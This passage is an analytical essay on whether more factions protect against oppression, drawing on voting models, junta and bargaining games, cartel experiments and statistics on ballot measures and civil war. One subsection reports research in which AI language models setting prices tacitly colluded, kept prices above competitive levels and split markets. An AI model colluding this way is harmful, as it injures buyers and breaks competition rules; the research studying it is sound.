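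If voters disagree about one issue, they form two camps on opposite sides of the centre, each at distance *r* from it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the centre, is then *r*². If the disagreement spreads evenly over *n* issues, the voters cover the surface of a sphere of radius *r*. The total variance is still *r*², but it divides equally among *n* directions, so the variance along any one of them is *r*²/*n*.

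A two-party election places voters on one axis, the line between the two candidates' positions. With four issues instead of one, the variance along that axis is a quarter as large and a typical voter is half as far from the centre on it, so elections look more moderate even though no voter has become less extreme.

Huang and colleagues argue that the reverse happens when national contests crowd out local ones. Candidates for Congress in every district then compete along the national axis, local disputes no longer divide them in different ways, and the legislature splits along one line. In their American data, turnout in primaries for governor fell relative to presidential primaries as voting in Congress became more one-dimensional. Variation between counties in presidential voting also rose sharply after 1990. These trends fit the model, but other changes in those decades may also explain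 them.

The result also depends on holding the total amount of disagreement fixed. If a dispute over a canal is added to one over a tariff, and people remain just as divided about the tariff, the variance along the tariff axis does not shrink. In 2021 the political scientist Jonathan Rodden reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that hostility between parties intensifies as issues multiply. Huang and colleagues explain that he holds the distance between the parties fixed, so each new issue gives them one more thing to disagree about. New issues therefore support Madison's argument only if they displace old quarrels or divide the old camps internally.

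When issues divide people differently, it becomes hard to say who "the majority" is. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that with three issues there may be nobody on the winning side every time. Among five voters, for instance, voters 1, 2 and 3 may carry the first issue, voters 3, 4 and 5 the second, and voters 1, 4 and 5 the third.

Another of Miller's examples is less reassuring. Five voters decide three issues by majority rule. Voters 1 and 2 are on the winning side every time, joined by voter 3 on the first issue, voter 4 on the second and voter 5 on the third. Each decision has a three-to-two majority, but voters 3, 4 and 5 each lose on two of the three issues. A minority can therefore get everything it wants under majority rule even though no majority supports its whole programme.

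### Combining, and resisting

Madison's second mechanism is the difficulty of acting together on a shared unjust aim. Suppose each group that a plan needs will join and keep its word with probability 0.9. With three factions, two must combine to form a majority, and they succeed with probability 0.9², or 81 percent. With 51 factions, 26 must combine, and the probability falls to 0.9²⁶, or about 6 percent. But if each group's probability is 0.99, the 26 succeed about 77 percent of the time. A modest improvement in communication or trust can therefore remove most of the protection that a large number of factions provides.

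The calculation also assumes that the plan needs all 26 groups. If 30 groups favour it and any 26 will do, the chance of success at 0.9 reliability rises from 6 percent to 82 percent. The need to act together is therefore a serious obstacle to a majority with no groups to spare, but a weak one if the majority is even slightly larger than necessary. It is a greater obstacle when the plan has to be secret, because each extra partner might reveal it. Sellers who want to fix prices face the same problem.

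Citizens who want to resist their government also have to combine. Suppose an unjust majority needs more than half of the factions, a successful defence against the government needs a third of them, and each faction is reliable with probability 0.9.

| Number of factions | Chance that an unjust majority can combine | Chance that defenders cannot combine | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
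| 9 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 21 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 51 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The average of the two dangers is lowest at an intermediate number of factions, which corresponds to Madison's mean extent. The exact number has no significance because it changes with the assumptions. If groups are reliable with probability 0.99, the best number of factions is about 240, so a country with better communications can safely be larger. The average also treats the two dangers as equally serious. Someone who thinks oppression by rulers is one and a half times as bad as oppression by a majority should prefer the three-faction republic to the others. Madison and Brutus could have agreed on every probability in the table and still disagreed about how big a republic should be.

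### Factions of unequal power

The examples so far give every bloc the same weight. When weights differ, a plain count of blocs can mislead, so political scientists often use the effective number of factions instead, which is one divided by the sum of the squared power shares. If five factions have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.28, and the effective number is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Five equal factions would have an effective number of exactly five. The sum of squares is the chance that two units of power picked at random belong to the same faction, so a country with a few dominant factions has an effective number close to the number of dominant ones.

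The measure works reasonably well in the model of motives. If each of the five unequal factions favours an unjust law with probability 0.3, and a coin toss settles ties, then factions with more than half the power support the law with probability 0.21. The probability is 0.22 for three equal blocs and 0.16 for five equal blocs, so the five unequal factions behave much like three or four equal ones.

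The effective number can also be badly misleading. If one faction has a share of 0.51 and 49 others have 0.01 each, the squares add up to 0.265 and the effective number is about 3.8, slightly higher than in the previous example. Yet the largest faction wins every vote by itself, so the chance that an unjust law passes is the chance that this faction wants it, 0.3. For Madison's purposes, whether any faction has more than half matters more than the effective number.

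The result also depends on which kind of power the shares measure. If five factions each have a fifth of the voters, their effective number is five. But if one of them holds 60 percent of the weapons and the others hold 10 percent each, the effective number measured by weapons is 2.5, and that one faction can defeat the other four together. Madison had this difference in mind when he wrote that a third of the people might conquer the rest.

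### Dividing a dollar among three

In a standard game-theory example of what happens with very few factions, three players divide a dollar, and any two can impose a division on the third. The blog post *split a dollar game* introduces this game as a simplified model of how parties share seats in the Swiss government.

Suppose the players start with a third each. Two of them can do better by taking 50 cents each and leaving the other player with nothing. The loser can then offer one of the winners 60 cents and keep 40, and the player left out of that deal can make a new offer. Any division can be overturned this way, because at least one player holds some money, and the other two can vote to take it and share it, which makes both of them better off.

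As in the vote trading over the tariff and the canal, losers can always hope to break up the winning alliance, but they may lose heavily in the meantime. Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, studied a version in which the three players are legislators who divide a new dollar in every round. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division. If at least two vote for it, it takes effect. Otherwise, the last round's division continues.

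In the equilibrium that Kalandrakis found, whoever makes the proposal ends up taking the whole dollar. A proposer needs only one partner, so after the first round at least one legislator has nothing. If one of the other two proposes next, they can take everything with that legislator's vote, because rejecting the proposal would only preserve a division that gives that legislator nothing. From then on two of the three always have nothing, and either will vote to transfer the dollar to the next proposer. It takes at most one round to exclude somebody, and after that there is a two-thirds chance in each round that a proposer takes everything, so the expected wait is at most 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 rounds.

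Each legislator can expect a third of the money in the long run, so the result is fair on average, but in any particular round one of them has everything. This is hardly what Madison meant by security, since people need their rights every year.

The players in this equilibrium react only to the last division. Players who remember earlier rounds can do better. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) credits the economists Bernheim and Slavov with showing in 2009 that repeated majority voting can have a lasting division, although a single vote has none. It also studies a harder case, in which one player has a veto. In a single round, the veto player takes the whole dollar, because no deal can pass without their vote and the other two can be played off against each other.

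If the game repeats, the three players can keep an equal division by expecting any departure from it to give the veto player the whole dollar in every later round. The veto player would gain from a departure but needs one of the others to agree to it. That accomplice could get at most a dollar today and nothing afterwards, so a player who values next round's money at two thirds or more of today's does at least as well by refusing and collecting a third in every round. But if the veto player can make secret side-payments to each of the others, the equal division collapses and the veto player takes the whole dollar every time. Three parties can thus restrain each other through an expected response, as long as private deals can't get around it.

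### Three who each fear being next

Players in the dollar game can lose only money, because the voting rules protect them from anything worse. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, considers people without that protection, such as members of a junta who can remove one another and cannot make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half the total can eliminate the rest. Members want first to survive and then to hold the largest possible share of the remaining power.

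Suppose three members have 5, 4 and 3 units of power. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could eliminate the other. If 5 and 4 got rid of 3, for example, 5 could then eliminate 4. The weaker member of any pair therefore refuses to join, and all three survive. A pair of unequal members, by contrast, never lasts, so Acemoglu and his co-authors expected three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

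The first Roman triumvirate fits this pattern. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared power until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and Caesar and Pompey were at war four years later. The second triumvirate fits less well. Octavian pushed out Lepidus in 36 BC while Antony did nothing effective to stop it, and Octavian defeated Antony within five years.

Adding members does not always make a group safer in this model. Suppose a fourth member with 10 units joins the three. The original three hold 12 units and would be stable without the newcomer, so they eliminate it. If four members are nearly equal, any three of them can drop the fourth and then be stable. When members are nearly equal, the groups that last have 3, 7 or 15 members, sizes that are one less than a power of two. A council of six shrinks to three, while a council of seven is stable, because the smallest subgroup that could take it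 over has four members and would then drop one of its own.

The stability of three depends on several conditions, and small changes can upset it.

- **Nobody outweighs the other two together.** With powers of 10, 4 and 3, the strongest member eliminates both of the others.
- **The members are not exactly equal.** If two had precisely the same power, neither could eliminate the other, so they could safely remove the third. Near-equality protects the three only because each pair has a member who knows they are the weaker one.
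- **A bare majority of power is enough to win.** Suppose an attack needs 60 percent of the power. Then 5 cannot eliminate 4, since 5 is only 56 percent of 9. The two can therefore trust each other, and together they have 75 percent of the total, enough to remove 3. A stronger defence makes the weakest member less safe.
- **Members think ahead and cannot bind themselves.** Members who ignore the next round will attack, and so will two who can make a promise that holds.

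The bare-majority condition is probably the most troublesome in practice, because attackers usually need a clear advantage. Two great powers that cannot conquer one another are in the position of 5 and 4, and in the model nothing then protects a weaker third party from them. Power is also hard to measure, and a party that wrongly thinks it is the stronger of a pair will join an attack it should refuse. The danger inside such groups is real. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, list palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition as the internal threats that nondemocratic regimes face.

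Stability in this sense also concerns only those who hold power. Three generals who are safe from one another may go on oppressing everyone else, perhaps more confidently than generals who have to watch their colleagues.

### How five can vote themselves down to three

Voting bodies have a milder version of the same problem, since a majority can use its votes to change who gets to vote. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, asked which voting rules would survive a vote to replace them if that vote were held under the existing rule. Gafni assumed that members prefer whichever rule will more often give them the outcome they want. The strictest useful test requires a rule to survive whatever the members collectively expect future votes to be about, with undecided members voting to keep the current rule.

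Only three kinds of rule pass the test: a dictatorship, majority voting among three particular members, and a rule under which one member has a veto but needs another member's support. Majority voting among five fails. Suppose members A, B and C expect three proposals, each favored by a different pair of them and opposed by everyone else. All three proposals would fail by three votes to two, so A, B and C would each get their way only once, on the proposal they oppose. If only A, B and C could vote, all three proposals would pass, and each of them would get their way twice. Since they hold three of the five votes, they can vote to exclude the other two.

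Majority voting among three members is safe from this because any two who agree already win. A new rule could help one of those two only when they disagree, and it would then hurt the other, so no two members would both vote for it.

Gafni also found two ways to protect larger bodies. In calculations for groups of four and five, some further rules survive if members consider what the next change might lead to, much as the weaker members of a junta do. The other is a separate rule for changing the rules. If replacing majority voting requires everyone's consent, the two members whom A, B and C want to exclude can refuse, and majority voting passes Gafni's test for any odd number of members. The American Constitution works somewhat like this, since an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states. Gafni doubts that such a barrier always works, because a group that controls budgets,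 appointments and emergency powers through ordinary votes may be able to make the higher rule ineffective.

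## Laboratory experiments on how many rivals it takes

The members of Gafni's committees and Acemoglu's juntas can usually foresee where a move will lead, but real people often can't, so their behavior in similar positions is worth observing. Economists have run many experiments with competing sellers who would all earn more if they kept prices high together. The buyers are the third party that these rivals could combine against. Since 2024, researchers have also had AI language models play the sellers. Other experiments have small groups divide money by majority vote.

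### Where few ends and many begins

Economists had long assumed that small groups of sellers cooperate and large ones compete, without saying how many sellers make a group large. Selten derived a dividing line from a model in *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973). Each seller first decides whether to join negotiations, without knowing what the others will do. Those who join can sign a binding agreement that limits how much each of them sells. Smaller supplies raise the price, and sellers who stayed out get the higher price too.

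Suppose that all the sellers together can earn at most 100. If everyone joins a cartel, three sellers get 33 each, four get 25 and five get 20. A seller who stays out while all the others restrict their sales earns 25, however many others there are. Staying out therefore gains nothing when there are four sellers, but when there are five it earns 25 instead of 20, so each would rather leave the restraint to the others. Selten calculated that a cartel is certain to form with two, three or four sellers, but that the probability falls to about 22 percent with five and about 1 percent with six. He expected the threshold to differ under other assumptions about costs and demand.

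Selten's model applies poorly to factions that want to oppress somebody. A seller outside a cartel profits from it, but a faction outside a ruling alliance is usually harmed by it, and so has good reason to join. The model better describes citizens who cooperate to defend themselves, since they have the reason Olson gave for leaving the effort to others. On this reading, large numbers break up an alliance against oppression more easily than an alliance to oppress.

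### Sellers who cannot talk

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, had experimental subjects act as sellers in groups of two, three, four or five. The sellers chose how much to produce over repeated rounds, without communicating. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding output down. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for sellers who each maximize their own profit, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of the larger groups drove the price nearly down to cost.

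The parameters of a later experiment illustrate these outcomes. The price is 81 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to produce. Four sellers acting as one would produce 10 units each and sell at 41. In the Nash equilibrium, where no seller gains by changing its output alone, they produce 16 each and the price is 17. In the most competitive outcome, they produce 20 each and the price is 1, which only covers the cost.

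Until recently it was unclear whether three sellers collude more than four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the earlier studies, added two experiments with 368 participants, and found that unspoken collusion falls at each step from two to three to four sellers. Practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. An earlier study had suggested that sellers who start out competing drift into collusion if they play for long enough, so Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs did drift into collusion, but no group of four became permanently collusive.

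Adding sellers also changes what each one stands to gain, which complicates the apparent support for Madison in the finding that protection arrives as early as the fourth rival. In the market just described, agreeing to restrict output raises each seller's profit from 711 to 800 if there are two sellers, and a seller who cheats makes 900 that round. With four sellers, agreeing raises each one's profit from 256 to 400, and cheating brings 625. The profit from agreeing is therefore 89 percent of the profit from cheating with two sellers, but only 64 percent with four.

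Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the effect of the number of sellers from the effect of their incentives to collude, using 360 participants. In the usual design, groups of two sellers produced 1.02 times the equilibrium amount on average, and groups of four produced 1.30 times. The researchers then adjusted the market so that the gains from agreeing and from cheating were the same for two, three and four sellers. The ratios became 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, so the number of sellers no longer affected average output.

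The number of sellers still affected individual choices. Under the adjusted design, sellers in pairs chose an output close to the collusive one in 5.8 of 20 rounds, against 3.0 in groups of four, but pairs also strayed further in the competitive direction, and the two tendencies cancelled out. The numbering of the options had a larger effect than the number of sellers. Many participants seem to have been drawn to the option labelled 10. Reversing the labels, so that 10 stood for a lower output, reduced average output by about 9 percent of the equilibrium amount.

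The number of factions is therefore partly a proxy for how much each gains by keeping an agreement and by breaking it. The number and the gains usually change together, because having more partners means a smaller share for each. But three factions might compete hard if any of them could win everything by a surprise move, and a dozen might keep an agreement if breaking it brought little.

### Sellers who can talk

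The sellers in those experiments had to guess at one another's intentions. Madison's second mechanism depends on how hard it is for people to discover a common aim and act on it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested something close to this with 168 participants at the University of Exeter. Groups of two, four, six or eight sellers each named a price from 0 to 100. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 computer-simulated buyers, and sellers who tied for lowest split the market. Most groups played 29 rounds without communicating and then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed, non-binding messages for a minute before naming a price.

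| Number of sellers | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Rounds at the full price of 100, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 60.5% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 74.6% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 23.7% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 12.3% |

Talking to each other led sellers to charge more in all 24 markets. It raised prices most in groups of four, since pairs already kept prices fairly high without talking. Groups of eight that talked charged slightly more than pairs that didn't.

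In standard theory, talk should hardly matter, because a promise nobody can enforce doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat. After the twentieth round of each phase, the experiment had a five-in-six chance of continuing after each round, so sellers could expect six more rounds, counting the current one. A seller who kept the agreement in a group of *n* could therefore expect 6/*n* times the value of the whole market, while one who undercut the others by a penny took the whole market once. Keeping the agreement was therefore at least as profitable as cheating in groups of up to six. Eight sellers should not have been able to keep an agreement, yet they kept the average price above 55.

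Their agreements were fragile, though. Prices in groups of eight fell over the talking phase, and agreements to charge 100 lasted 3.6 rounds on average, against 16.0 in groups of four. After a round with a price below 99, pairs returned to 100 in the next round 19 percent of the time, while groups of eight did so 1 percent of the time. So having more rivals still gave some protection against collusion when people could talk, but much less than preventing them from talking did.

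Six extra groups of four sellers could chat in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price in the second phase stayed at 67.0, while groups of four that had never talked charged 6.0. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because groups that played both phases in silence charged about 6 in the second. Rivals who have learned to trust each other apparently need much less communication afterwards. This finding should worry a follower of Madison most, because barriers to communication may not do much once factions have met.

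Fonseca and Normann warn against treating any number of sellers in their results as a general threshold, and their market was unusually harsh because the lowest price won all the sales. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a gentler version in which two, four or six sellers chose quantities. Pairs again found it easier than larger groups to collude without talking. When sellers can already profit from unspoken cooperation, they have less reason to risk an illegal meeting, so counting exposed conspiracies can understate collusion in the smallest groups. The same problem arises in looking for collusion between two or three political powers, which may never need a secret pact.

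A computer program simulated the buyers in these experiments, so they could not organise, find out about the messages or punish anybody. The experiments therefore test only whether rivals combine, which is half of Madison's question, and not whether their victims can resist. They also leave out force. A seller in Exeter could punish a cheat only by cutting prices, which hurt everyone in the group, whereas members of a ruling alliance can sometimes jail a defector, so political alliances may last longer than these experiments suggest.

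### Dividing money by majority vote

Most bargaining experiments with small groups follow a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A computer picks one member of the group to propose how to divide a sum of money, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the computer picks again. Under majority rule, a selfish proposer offers just enough money to just enough members to win the vote. Suppose the group has three members and the sum halves after each failure. If the proposal fails, each member can expect, on average, a third of the remaining half, or about 17 percent of the original sum. The proposer should therefore offer one person 17 percent, give the other nothing, and keep 83 percent.

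Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested the effect of group size with 101 Oxford students in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014). Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50. The students played 15 games, each in a new group, and the sum halved after every failed vote.

In the groups of three that used majority rule, 30 percent of opening proposals gave one person nothing. Roughly another fifth gave one person less than 20 percent of the money, so about half shut somebody out or nearly did. The students were more generous at first, when about two thirds of proposals in the first game split the money roughly equally among all three people, but only about a third did in the last five games. Since 88 percent of the proposals in these groups passed, the outcomes cannot have been very different from the proposals.

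The same thing happened in the groups of seven. Across all games, 45 percent of proposals gave money to a bare majority of four and nothing to the other three, while 42 percent included everybody. Bare-majority proposals were twice as common in the last game as in the first.

Few proposers were as greedy as the theory predicts. Only two of the 360 opening proposals in the groups of three claimed more than 60 percent for the proposer, and the most common claim was exactly half. People who cut out the third person usually split the money evenly with their partner. Riker's bare majorities did form, but their members kept sharing equally with each other even as they became less willing to share with the person left out, a pattern also familiar in politics.

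Miller and Vanberg's earlier paper, *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reports a 2003 experiment by Guillaume Fréchette and colleagues in which proposers in groups of five again formed bare majorities and shared more evenly within them than theory predicts. Predicting who will be left out is much harder. In *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining*, Diermeier and Morton (2005) had three players divide a fixed sum under a rule that gave their votes different weights. The standard model predicted the proposer's choice of partner hardly better than a coin flip.

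Two later studies that Miller and Vanberg cite found that proposers win noticeably larger shares when players can chat before the vote, probably because players who fear being left out bid against one another for a place in the majority. Giving one of three players a veto raises that player's share and slows agreement.

Requiring everybody's consent protects the third person almost completely. Under a unanimity rule, 95 percent of proposals gave everyone a significant share. Unanimity also caused delay, as Buchanan and Tullock had argued it would. In groups of three, 26 percent of opening proposals failed under unanimity and 12 percent under majority rule, and each failure destroyed half the money. In groups of seven, 33 percent failed under unanimity and 25 percent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg's earlier experiment, in which each failure destroyed only a tenth of the money, had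 also found individuals more inclined to vote no under unanimity. That difference mostly disappeared in the later experiment, perhaps because each failure destroyed more money.

Students who got nothing in a game lost only a share of a windfall. They kept a £4 fee for turning up, and a few minutes later they joined a new group with the same vote as everyone else. Political losers can rarely count on that. The experimenter enforced the rules, and the winners could not spend their money on changing them or on shutting the loser out of the next vote, as the members of a junta can. These games come close to the world of Nicholas Miller's pluralism, in which losers always play again, but even there equal sharing declined within an hour. It is hard to say what larger stakes would do. People may hesitate to ruin somebody even if they would happily deny them £7, or they may find a large prize harder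 to share.

### Language models as sellers

The economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer began the current work on AI sellers with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had two copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, set prices for competing firms over several hundred rounds. Each copy received past prices and profits and could leave notes for its own later rounds, but the two could not exchange messages. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level and stayed there.

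Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Adding a reminder that undercutting a rival sells more units lowered prices, though they stayed above the competitive level. The models wrote in their notes about the risk of starting a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices up. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's human sellers were sensitive to something equally trivial, the labels on their options. But human managers do not all see the same wording. If thousands of firms run the same model with similar instructions, one phrase could push all of them in the same direction, like the shared influences that undo Madison's first mechanism in the simple models.

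Other studies have varied what the models can do. Ryan Lin and colleagues had models sell more than one good in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). The models tended to divide the market, each concentrating on a different product, an arrangement Lowi had complained of among American interest groups. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues let sellers message one another in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). Collusion increased, as it had among the students in Exeter, and some models were more prone to it than others.

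*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, bears most directly on the number of rivals. Identical open-source models held prices about a fifth above the competitive level. When the agents differed in how much weight they gave to future profits, the margin fell to about a tenth. Adding more competing models broke up the collusion, and so did matching a language model against a simpler learning program. On this evidence, the number of rivals affects collusion among AI agents as well as among people.

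Mixing stronger and weaker models did not have that effect. When a larger model faced a smaller one, one tended to lead on price and the other to follow, which made the high prices more stable. In the junta model, inequality had the opposite effect because it made the weaker member of any pair afraid to join. The results probably differ because a small seller who follows a large one risks only some profit, while the weaker general risks being removed next.

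## Statistical studies of size, diversity and oppression

Players in laboratory experiments risk only a few pounds or some simulated profit. To study cases where people can lose their rights, political scientists and economists have compared records from many places to see whether larger or more varied societies treat minorities better. The records closest to Madison's worry come from American ballot measures, in which voters decide other people's rights directly.

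### Ballot measures and the size of the electorate

About half of the American states allow initiatives, in which citizens draft a law, collect signatures and put it to a popular vote. In a referendum, voters accept or reject a law that usually comes from the legislature. Barbara Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, examined more than three decades of initiatives and referenda on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved more than three quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referenda. Gamble blamed this on the lack of an elected assembly to filter what the majority wants.

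Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in the closing chapter of *Citizens as Legislators* (1998), a book they edited with Caroline Tolbert. They thought Gamble had used only half of Madison's argument, since Federalist No. 10 relies on the size of the republic as well as on representation. Most of Gamble's cases were local measures that had happened to attract journalists or academics, so they were a poor sample of all such votes. They also came mostly from small places, where Madison would have expected the most oppression.

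Donovan and Bowler collected every statewide measure on gay rights or AIDS between 1977 and 1995. Three of the 11 passed, and Donovan and Bowler counted two of those as hostile to a minority. That is 18 percent of the 11 measures, compared with 82 percent for Gamble's local cases. They also cited Kenneth Wald, James Button and Barbara Rienzo, who had found that population was the largest difference between communities with gay rights ordinances and those without.

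Eleven votes are too few to show that state electorates were unusually tolerant. Voters approved 38 percent of all state initiatives between 1898 and 1992, and if each of the 11 had a 38 percent chance of passing, three or fewer would still pass about a third of the time. When Donovan and Bowler added the statewide votes in Gamble's other areas, about half had outcomes that may have restricted minorities, which is lower than Gamble's rate but higher than 38 percent. Large cities also tend to have more gay residents, more graduates and better-organised campaigners than small towns, and any of these differences, rather than population, could explain the ordinances.

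Votes on same-sex marriage were soon a harder test of the size argument. Daniel Lewis (2008), in *Majority Rule*, lists 30 statewide votes on banning it between 1998 and 2006. The bans won nearly 70 percent of the vote on average, and only Arizona's failed, with 48 percent in 2006. In California, the most populous state, 61 percent voted for the ban, and in Texas 76 percent did. Donovan, in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities* (2013), dates the support for gay rights in larger jurisdictions to the period before the marriage debate.

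Representatives behaved much the same way. Lewis counts 45 states that banned recognition of same-sex marriage, and 38 of them passed their first ban through the legislature. A Hawaii court had suggested in 1993 that refusing such marriages might be unconstitutional, and in 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which excused states from recognising same-sex marriages from other states. Sixteen states adopted bans that year and nine more followed in 1997. One court case and one federal law had moved many states at once, and most groups in most states opposed same-sex marriage at the time. In the simple models, extra blocs gave little protection when many blocs moved together or when most already favoured the oppressive measure. The Supreme Court ended the remaining bans in 2015.

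### States with and without direct votes

Gamble's figures cover only popular votes, so they cannot show whether legislatures would have treated minorities better. Lewis therefore compared states with and without direct votes. He searched bills and ballot measures in all 50 states from 1995 to 2004 and found 600 proposals aimed at gay people, speakers of foreign languages or affirmative action (programmes that favour minorities in hiring or admissions).

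| Target of the proposal | Number of proposals | Passed in states with direct votes | Passed in other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 335 | 26.1% | 13.2% |
| Speakers of foreign languages | 148 | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| Affirmative action | 117 | 8.9% | 0% |
| All | 600 | 19.6% | 8.8% |

Lewis's comparison, *Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2011), counts laws that legislatures passed as well as popular votes, since a legislature that fears an initiative may act first. He argues that in Florida and other states, the mere possibility of a popular vote made officials more responsive to the majority.

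However, states were not randomly assigned the initiative. Most of those that have it lie west of the Mississippi and adopted it early in the twentieth century, and their voters and parties differ from those of the East. Lewis's way of counting may also exaggerate the gap. Opponents of affirmative action in New Jersey, which has no initiative, introduced two bills in every session, and each time the bills died in committee. Each reintroduction adds to the count of failures in states without direct votes, though the dispute is the same.

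Lax and Phillips (2009) studied eight policies that matter to gay people, including marriage, adoption, hate-crime laws and protection from discrimination at work. After accounting for public opinion on each policy, they found that direct democracy did not significantly affect whether states enacted it. This is compatible with Lewis's conclusion that direct votes endanger a minority mainly when the majority is already against it. In *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?* (2010), Vatter and Danaci similarly found that the effect of a popular vote depends heavily on how well integrated the minority is and whether people see it as an out-group.

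Lewis reviews work by Deborah Schildkraut (2001) and Robert Preuhs (2005) on laws making English a state's official language. They found that as the foreign-born population grew, states with the initiative became more likely to adopt such laws, while states without it became less likely. More variety therefore went with less protection in states with the initiative and more protection in the others. Madison assumed that a new group adds another interest for majorities to contend with, but newcomers who can't yet vote add no votes and may still alarm voters.

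California is large and varied enough to test Madison's argument fairly. In 1994 Californians voted to bar illegal immigrants from schooling, medical care and social services, and in 1996, with 54 percent in favour, they ended affirmative action by the state. Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002) found that racial and ethnic minorities, Latinos above all, regularly lost votes on racially targeted measures. But these measures made up less than 5 percent of propositions since 1978, and across all propositions minority voters were no more likely to lose than white voters. Nicholas Miller's cross-cutting majorities seem to have worked on most subjects but failed on the few that mattered most to the losers, and winning on other subjects, such as bonds, would hardly make up for losing access to schooling.

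Madison also expected larger constituencies to elect better representatives. Pappas, Mendez and Herrick (2009) compared the states' bans on same-sex marriage with their hate-crime laws and found that larger constituencies were associated with more of both. Legislators with many constituents may be quicker to pass laws of any kind. The result gives Madison no clear support, though a sample of only 50 states cannot settle much.

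### Two equal blocs or ten small groups

Economists who study civil war have directly measured how populations divide into groups, usually by language, ethnicity or religion. They have used three measures, which can rank the same country very differently.

- **Fractionalization** is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. If each group's share of the population is *s*, it equals 1 − Σ*s*², which is also one minus the inverse of the effective number of groups.
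- **Polarization**, as José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol measure it, is 4Σ*s*²(1 − *s*). It reaches its maximum of 1 when two groups have half the population each.
- **Dominance**, in the work of Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, means that the largest group has between 45 and 90 percent of the population.

In a country with two groups of 50 percent each, two people picked at random belong to different groups half the time, so fractionalization is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Polarization is 4 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1. A country with ten groups of 10 percent each is much more fractionalized, at 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, but much less polarized, at 4 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.36.

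| Groups in the country | Fractionalization | Polarization | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Three of 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.89 | No |
| Ten of 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 | No |
| One of 90%, one of 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 | Yes |
| One of 51%, 49 of 1% | 0.74 | 0.53 | Yes |

Polarization is the same for the country with ten equal groups as for the one where 90 percent of the people face the other 10 percent. That is reasonable in a study of civil war, because a tenth of the population rarely has much chance of winning one. But the two countries differ greatly in their risk of oppression, because the large group in the second can always outvote the small one. Dominance is the measure closest to Madison's majority faction. It also shows that the lopsided country in the last row has a dominant group, although that country looks safely divided when measured by fractionalization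 or the effective number of factions.

In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), Collier and Hoeffler studied 161 countries and nearly 80 civil wars from 1960 to 1999. They estimated the chance that a war would start in each five-year period from a country's income, exports, geography, history and ethnic make-up. Ethnic dominance, in which the largest group makes up 45 to 90 percent of the population, nearly doubled the risk, though the estimate was imprecise. They reasoned that a group of this size is large enough to rule alone and still has a minority worth exploiting. Societies with many groups were otherwise safer than uniform ones. Larger populations had more wars, roughly in proportion to their size, as would happen if every million people had the same chance of starting one.

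Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, used data on 138 countries for the same four decades. After allowing for income, population and other differences, they found no statistically significant relation between fractionalization and civil war, but more polarized countries had more civil war. This helps explain why economists had found so little when they looked only at fractionalization. If the danger is greatest with two or three large groups and lower with one group or many small ones, it will not rise or fall steadily with fractionalization. Three equal groups have a polarization of 0.89, so moving from two blocs to three lowers polarization very little on this measure.

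The main weakness is that they counted every period in which a war was going on, so a war lasting 20 years counts several times. Their later work found that wars last longer in polarized countries, which could account for part of the result even if polarization did little to start wars. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) looked only at the start of wars, in 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. After adjusting for income per head, they found that more diverse countries were no more likely to have a war start. They also found no notable extra risk where a majority group lived beside a sizeable minority. The evidence that dominance causes war is therefore weak, and the evidence for polarization is somewhat better but still inconclusive.

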